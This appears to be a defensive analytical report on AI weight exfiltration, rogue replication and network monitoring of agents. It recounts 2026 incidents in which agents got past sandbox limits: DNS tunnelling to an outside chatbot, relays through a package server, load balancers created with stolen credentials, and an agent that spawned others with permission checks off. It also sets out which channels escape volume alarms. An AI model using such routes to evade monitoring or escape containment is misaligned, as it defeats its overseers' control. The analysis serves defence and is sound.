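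Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to protect the integrity of the model's output, but such a check could help an egress monitor too, because a transfer labelled as answers to customers would have to contain text the model had produced.

Once the weights have been moved, running the model produces very little traffic. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second sends about 250 bytes a second before protocol overhead, or 21.6 megabytes a day. That is about as much data as 35 seconds of high-definition video, and at that rate the copy would take 127 years to write 1 TB. The 731-megabyte private file that agents fetched through OpenAI's package server in July is equivalent to 34 days of this output.

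Overhead raises these numbers but doesn't change the conclusion. If every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of headers and formatting, the daily total is about 890 megabytes. An agent that runs on a different machine from its model also has to resend its history with each request. With a history of 100,000 tokens and a request every 30 seconds, that adds about 1.4 gigabytes a day.

Like cryptocurrency mining, a single running copy produces too little traffic to set off any volume alarm on a cloud network. A monitor would have to detect it by its destination or by the timing of a streamed answer. A 1 TB transfer stands out at the boundary around the weights because few legitimate transfers of that size need to cross it. On some other networks it would be ordinary, since companies make backups of that size every night.

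### Dividing a model between distant machines

A model running on one server sends out only the text it generates. Someone with several small machines in different places would have to split the model across them, and the parts would have to exchange data for every token.

The simplest way to split a model across sites is to give each site a block of consecutive layers, the stages through which the model processes a token. BLOOM, an openly published model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, passes 14,336 numbers from one layer to the next for each token. At two bytes a number, that is about 29 kilobytes per token across each link between sites, compared with five bytes for the token's text. At 50 tokens a second, each link carries 11.5 megabits a second, or 1 TB in eight days. Reading input also produces heavy traffic. A model of this width would send 2.9 gigabytes across each link to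 read 100,000 tokens.

Distance also slows the model down. With four sites and a 40-millisecond delay between them, each token takes three hops forward and one back, or 160 milliseconds. A single conversation would run at about six tokens a second, and the sites would have to handle eight conversations at once to reach 50 tokens a second in total.

Splitting each layer between sites requires much more communication. The machines would have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 140 times per token for BLOOM's 70 layers. At 50 tokens a second, that would take 1.6 gigabits a second in each direction. But the sites could not generate tokens that fast, because a 40-millisecond delay on each of the 140 exchanges would add 5.6 seconds per token.

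Training a model across several sites produces far more traffic than answering questions. In the standard method, every site sends a correction for each parameter after every training step. With a trillion parameters, one byte per correction and a step every 30 seconds, each site would send about 267 gigabits a second. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets sites train separately for many steps before comparing results. With eight groups of machines, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Those tests used small language models, so applying the same factor to a trillion parameters is a rough guess. At that reduction, each site would still send an average of 533 megabits a second, equivalent to the full weights nearly six times a day.

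| Activity | Average rate | Volume in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 1 TB of weights over a fast connection | 10 gigabits a second | 1 TB, finished in 13 minutes |
| Copying 1 TB of weights over a slow connection | 10 megabits a second | 108 gigabytes |
| One copy writing text, before overhead | 2 kilobits a second | 21.6 megabytes |
| One copy writing text, one token per packet | 82 kilobits a second | 890 megabytes |
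| BLOOM split by layers, at each gap | 11.5 megabits a second | 124 gigabytes |
| Training 1 trillion parameters with 500 times less communication, per site | 533 megabits a second | 5.8 TB |
| High-definition video, for comparison | 5 megabits a second | 54 gigabytes |

Splitting a model therefore again produces traffic on the scale of a slow theft, for as long as the model runs. Uploading 124 gigabytes every day would be odd for a home connection but not for a cloud server. Many newer models are narrower than BLOOM for their size, which would reduce the volume. A constant exchange of equal-sized messages between machines with unrelated owners is probably a better clue than volume, and a provider that carried traffic for several of the sites could look for it.

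A copy with suitable hardware has no reason to split itself across distant machines. A single server often holds eight graphics processors, so one or two servers would meet the minimum that Bollinger and colleagues' interviewee gave for a frontier-capable model. Traffic between distant parts of a model would therefore mainly expose an improvised operation that could not get such servers.

### What the byte count leaves out

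All these figures depend on the size of the model. Weights stored at two bytes per parameter take twice as long to copy as weights stored at one byte. The 32-billion-parameter model that the PROMPTSTEAL malware queried would occupy 32 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which would take 26 seconds to copy on the fast connection and seven hours on the slow one. A defender also has to allow for some compression, so the size on disk is an upper estimate of the traffic.

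Stealing a disk produces no network traffic. Anthropic's list of possible attacks includes device theft and break-ins at its offices. In October 2026 it added goals for physical security at its own data centres, which it is now building in greater numbers.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them. Many companies routinely download such models, as Hugging Face's investigators did with GLM-5.2, so a defender can learn very little from a large transfer from a public site. Egress limits are therefore less useful when open models are nearly as good as closed ones. The writer at ai.rud.is considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but gives no test results.

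People can also use a closed model without taking it. In April 2026, according to the same blog, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The contractors did not reach the weights, so an egress limit would not have detected this. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

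An unauthorised copy might also stay inside the developer's network and run on the company's own processors, so no weights would have to leave that network. Anthropic's February report lists a "persistent rogue internal deployment" as a separate risk from an escape.

An incident in the August report shows how activity inside a developer can go unobserved, although it involved no copying of weights and no human attacker. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

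Inside its own network, a developer can read transcripts instead of counting bytes. Anthropic's monitors check 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. At 0.2%, an agent would have to make about 346 requests for there to be an even chance that the monitor had read at least one.

### Could a hidden copy be shut down?

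METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 for an AI system that can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with changing conditions. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines how such systems might spread and cause harm. According to an AI-written digest of the analysis, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue AI.

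A hundred copies that each write 50 tokens a second together produce 25 kilobytes a second, less than a video call. If they run on rented servers in several countries, no internet provider would find them by traffic volume. An investigator who did find one would still have to identify its owner, persuade the hosting company to act, and repeat the process for the other 99.

But a copy has to get those servers first, and that leaves more evidence than running on them. Renting eight graphics processors at, say, $3 an hour each costs $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. Someone has to pay from an account, and the hosting company has a record of the payment, the customer's details and the use of the hardware. Spreading also produces large transfers, since sending the weights to a separate site for each of the hundred copies would move 100 TB in total.

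These records belong to different companies, most of which have no reason to suspect anything. A hosting company would see a customer who pays on time and keeps eight processors busy, as thousands of legitimate customers do. If the copy's model is openly published, the download looks normal too. Investigators could probably use the records to trace a copy once it had done something to attract attention, but they would struggle to find one that hadn't. METR's doubts about a shutdown therefore seem reasonable for copies that don't need to attack anyone. They are less convincing for copies that fund themselves through fraud or break-ins, because victims complain and each complaint gives investigators an address or a payment to follow.

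METR nevertheless gave the threat a lower priority. According to the digest, METR stopped prioritising a particular evaluation threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on testing more basic abilities, such as adaptation and general autonomy. An AI system would need these abilities to survive on its own or to cause harm in other ways.

### Tests of replication

AISI tested the separate stages more directly in RepliBench, published in April 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of systems with simple protections.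 They had trouble passing the identity checks that financial and cloud companies use, and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

Success on separate tasks doesn't show that a model could complete the whole sequence. If a model had an independent 50% chance of passing each of the four stages, it would get through all four only about 6% of the time. Allowing ten attempts is also generous, since a bank or cloud company that rejects nine suspicious applications may well examine the tenth. RepliBench did not measure whether a network monitor would have noticed the model's activity.

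The age of the results matters more, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before Anthropic introduced its egress controls and the models of 2026 are far more capable. The agent whose Tor traffic alerted AISI in July 2026 had used Tor to get past a real website's sign-up checks and register accounts. Such checks are a weaker barrier than a bank's identity check, but getting past them helped to expose the agent.

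### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, considers what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three measures that one country could in principle take quickly and alone: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics over a wide area, shutting down the global internet, or deploying a specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system.

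According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), RAND found none of the three reliable because of great uncertainty, catastrophic side effects and very high practical barriers.

The traffic figures suggest one reason to doubt that an internet shutdown would work. It would immediately stop a model split between distant sites, and it would cut other copies off from their victims, their tools and each other. But a copy on a single server can keep running without a connection and resume its work when the network returns. The shutdown would also deprive defenders of the cloud records and remote access they would need to find that copy.

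More targeted responses depend on knowing where the copies are and who is responsible for them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. If the attack came from rented servers, the victims' logs would show the hosting company's addresses. To find out whose model was running, officials would need the company's billing records or the servers themselves.

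## Monitoring after the July 2026 attack: OpenAI's new controls and the US guidance

A developer is much more likely to stop a rogue agent inside its own network than to find copies on other people's servers later. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human instruction, the company published a plan in its August technical report to isolate its research network more tightly and monitor it more closely. Much of that work was still in progress when the report was published.

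### OpenAI's August plan

OpenAI is reducing the number of outside destinations that its research clusters can reach. High-risk workloads lose all internet access, direct or through another service, except for a web cache where a task needs one. For other research workloads, OpenAI decides case by case whether to approve requests to fetch live pages through the cache.

This addresses the main failure of July, when the containers could not contact outside machines but the package server fetched whatever the agents requested. OpenAI has removed that server from the sandboxes. The weak point now is any approved service that forwards requests. In May, agents in another workload used the web cache to set up a relay on Hugging Face. A cache that still fetches live pages for some workloads could allow something similar.

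High-risk code must also run inside virtual machines with two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the cluster. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct connection but allowed it out through the package server. A second layer therefore helps only if it does not allow the same exceptions as the first. If engineers copied both allowlists from one file, a mistake in that file would create the same gap in both layers.

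Another measure should prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents with stolen administrator rights created public load balancers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them to internal machines. These load balancers may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to incoming traffic.

OpenAI is also introducing a common baseline of logs for all its research environments, covering identity, networking and the control plane (the commands that create and reconfigure machines). Collecting identity records everywhere makes sense because the alert of 19 July came from them. The baseline may still miss a message board like the one in July, because it would show up only in the package server's own request log, which OpenAI does not list.

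Most of the July traffic used connections that OpenAI had approved, and the plan adds three kinds of detection for such connections. Intrusion detection looks for signs of an attack, exfiltration detection looks for data that should not leave, and volumetric detection measures how much data passes. Volumetric detection can catch a theft of model weights but not agents that exchange short notes.

Finally, OpenAI is adding tripwires, such as fake passwords. Like honeypots, these should cause few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. Agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July. If OpenAI had added 50 fake credentials to them, an agent that tried 20 at random would have had a 64% chance of using at least one fake. In a hacking test, though, the fakes have to be outside anything the agents have permission to attack. Otherwise staff will dismiss the alert as part of the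 exercise, as they did with the port sweep in June.

### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI set two time limits for responding to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, which don't apply to its network sensors. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

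This reverses the default of 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue. If each step takes its full 30 minutes, the agents keep working for an hour after the monitor flags them, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI gives no target for how quickly the monitor should flag the activity.

The plan has no comparable deadline for a port sweep or a refused connection. OpenAI is developing rules for escalating alerts by severity. The rules will cover security signals, including attempts to get around a boundary. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

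### The DNS incident of 20 September

Twenty-five days after OpenAI published the plan, an agent in a training run got around the network restrictions. Again, no human attacker took part.

A DNS resolver answers a program's domain name lookups. If it doesn't know a name, it forwards the lookup to an outside server responsible for that domain. The owner of that server can read the name and put text in the reply, so a sandbox without web access can still exchange messages with the outside if its resolver forwards lookups freely. DNS filtering makes the resolver answer only for permitted names.

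Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The agent's task was to use biographical clues and an offline copy of the web to find information about the author of a blog post. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried to reach other search engines directly and failed. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's data for the answer. Then it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request.

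The agent then found that the training environment's DNS resolver could reach the internet. It used a public domain service to pass questions to an outside chatbot, and after some failures it received a correct answer to a test question about the capital of France. It sent 18 more questions this way. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four it asked for ways to search the web, fetch sites or open a tunnel.

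An alarm based on traffic volume would have been useless here. A DNS name can hold at most 253 characters, so the 18 questions came to less than five kilobytes in total if each fitted into one lookup. The content and context of the lookups were much better evidence. The lookups carried questions to a chatbot and followed a refused connection to a chatbot. They also came from an environment that should have needed few outside lookups, because its web pages were stored offline. Combining the proxy's log with the resolver's log would have provided strong grounds for an alert.

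As on 9 July, the network blocked a direct connection, and the agent then used a shared service that forwarded its requests. In its August plan, OpenAI had promised to limit alternative paths through shared services, and a DNS resolver is such a service. Either OpenAI had not yet applied the plan to this environment or its engineers had overlooked the resolver. After the incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted DNS lookups to an approved list.

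An alert fired, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. Business Standard does not identify the monitor that raised the alert or say how long after the agent's first lookup it came, so the incident can't be counted as a success for network monitoring in particular. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August plan allows for ruling out a false alarm.

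OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". In fact, the model could reach the internet. Monitoring did detect this attempt, but the alert did not stop the agent promptly.

### The pause and what followed

OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further.

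Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake. OpenAI's report gives the date as 20 September. This matches the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, communicate across isolation boundaries and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before resuming training, and it now bars internet access when training its frontier models.

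In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI says it found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a hidden route that takes some skill to exploit, or an easy route that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety depends on how fast staff respond, which was the problem on 20 September.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside reviewers, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Flaws that let agents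 avoid monitoring are a good reason to keep network logs on separate machines, since the logs may record a connection that the monitor reading the agents' actions missed.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By his own tally, the true number is probably above 80.

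### The US guidance of 16 October

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint advice on such incidents on 16 October. Its title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document contains ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

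The guidance is voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the fullest published summary, reports that the document explicitly says it is not legal or compliance advice. The article still predicts that courts and insurers will treat the guidance as a benchmark for reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to follow it.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. They exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions in something the agent read. The distinction makes sense for deciding what to fix, but a responder often can't apply it at first. When Alibaba's firewall flagged mining on its training servers, the team suspected an outside intruder until it read the agent's logs.

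To isolate agents, the guidance advises operators to give them only the access they need, use disposable machines where possible, and send all necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist. It singles out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. It also advises operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities often.

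For detection, the agencies recommend that operators define what each agent may do and monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host and the network. Agents must have no access to the monitors or their logs. The agencies also recommend canaries, which are tripwires that reveal when an agent has gone outside its boundary. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, they also advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families. Several models could have helped METR's investigators, who relied on one of the models involved in the attack to read the transcripts.

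The logs should be tamper-resistant and timestamped, with enough detail to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. Operators should also keep network logs and records of actions the system refused, to the extent an investigation requires them.

Under the guidance, operators should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including any that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. The guidance creates no new duty to report, but operators should meet any existing legal duty to report to CISA or the police, and voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

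### The two sets of measures compared

| Measure | OpenAI's August plan | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Short approved list, with no live internet for high-risk work | Strict allowlist and a monitored gateway |
| Isolation | Virtual machines and two independent network layers | Least access necessary and disposable machines |
| Logs | Common baseline for identity, network and control plane | Tamper-resistant, timestamped records, including refused actions |
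| Detection | Intrusion, exfiltration and volume, with more host sensors | Monitoring of model, software, host and network |
| Decoys | Tripwires and automated probes of the controls | Canaries |
| Response | Notification in 30 minutes, then a pause if doubt remains after 30 more | Automatic shutdown of the affected agent and a pause for similar ones |
| Restart | Separate approval for each workload | Tests of monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown tools before restarting |
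| Notifying outsiders | "Where appropriate" | Every party whose systems an agent compromised |

OpenAI is more specific about the network. It names the kinds of detection it will apply to approved connections, requires two independent layers, and sets time limits that outsiders can check.

The guidance is stronger on refused actions, which came before the escape on both 9 July and 20 September. It is also stronger on restarting, where the agencies suggest replaying an incident to confirm that the new controls would catch it. But a replay alone would have been falsely reassuring after OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, because OpenAI had blocked the flaw from June and the agents found another. The searches by OpenAI's own agents during the September pause were a better test.

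Notification is the other large difference. A firm commitment to notify every affected party would probably have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion after finding it, though it would not have helped OpenAI find the intrusion sooner.

The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the guidance's list of layers to monitor omits identity records, such as the use of access tokens. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the 19 July alert supports his point, and OpenAI's baseline does include identity. He also points out that the guidance addresses developers and testers, although around half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party.

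NIST's next steps may cover some of this. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that conventional network, host and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents. They also doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent with access to many services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response advice and is considering changes to its logging advice.

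### What tighter monitoring costs

Researchers lose access to live data. A model trained to search an offline copy of the web gets no practice with pages that change, and someone has to spend time approving each exception.

Restrictions can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to contain. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task that required Google Drive files it could not reach, and the agent attacked the package server to try to get them. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The agent in the 20 September case also began looking for other routes after its search tool failed. A shorter allowlist may therefore lead to more escape attempts unless developers check that agents can still complete their tasks.

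False alarms are more disruptive when developers pause any run they are unsure about. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, a summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, says that one laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. This is evidently Anthropic's audit, although the first reports of it counted three break-ins. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would raise 141 false alarms alongside the six real ones. Checking them at half an hour each would take one reviewer about 70 hours, which a large developer could easily manage. But if reviewers couldn't clear a fifth of them in time, they would have to pause 28 harmless runs, or 282 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Pausing one run does little harm, but the guidance also recommends pausing similar agents, and in September a single real incident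 halted OpenAI's most advanced work for 11 days.

In 2021, after human intruders had reached federal agencies through the software supplier SolarWinds, the US government told agencies to keep far more logs. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed a 2023 deadline, and that agencies cited a lack of staff as one of their difficulties. In May 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the rules, concluding that keeping huge quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor worth the money for most agencies.

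The replacement requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months, and Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) adds that the logs must remain retrievable for a year. Six months would have covered the longer delays in the 2026 AI cases. For instance, according to TechRadar, nobody noticed for 72 days that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A year would have been too short for the backdoor that Mandiant found after almost 400 days.

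CISA also warns that the logs an organisation collects may be unusable if they arrive late, lack detail or have unreliable timestamps. METR's researchers had this problem with OpenAI's transcripts, which gave no times for individual actions. Flow records are cheap to store. At 200 bytes each, 10 million a day come to 730 gigabytes a year, less than one copy of a large model's weights. Operators will spend more on keeping the transcripts, saved weights and test environments that the guidance asks them to preserve after an incident, and on people to review them.

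Outside a laboratory, the same monitoring records people as well as agents. Almost all traffic in a training sandbox comes from software, but a gateway that decrypts an office's traffic can also expose employees' medical searches and private messages. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guidance on keeping evidence with their privacy duties before an incident.

A company can partly address this by giving each agent its own credentials, as the TechRadar article recommends, so that it can monitor the agent's account without monitoring the user's. This does not protect the instructions the user gives the agent. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. A company could log only the commands, but the request is often the only record of what the agent had permission to do. It could instead store the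 requests under separate protection and let investigators open one only after an alert about the account of the agent that received it.
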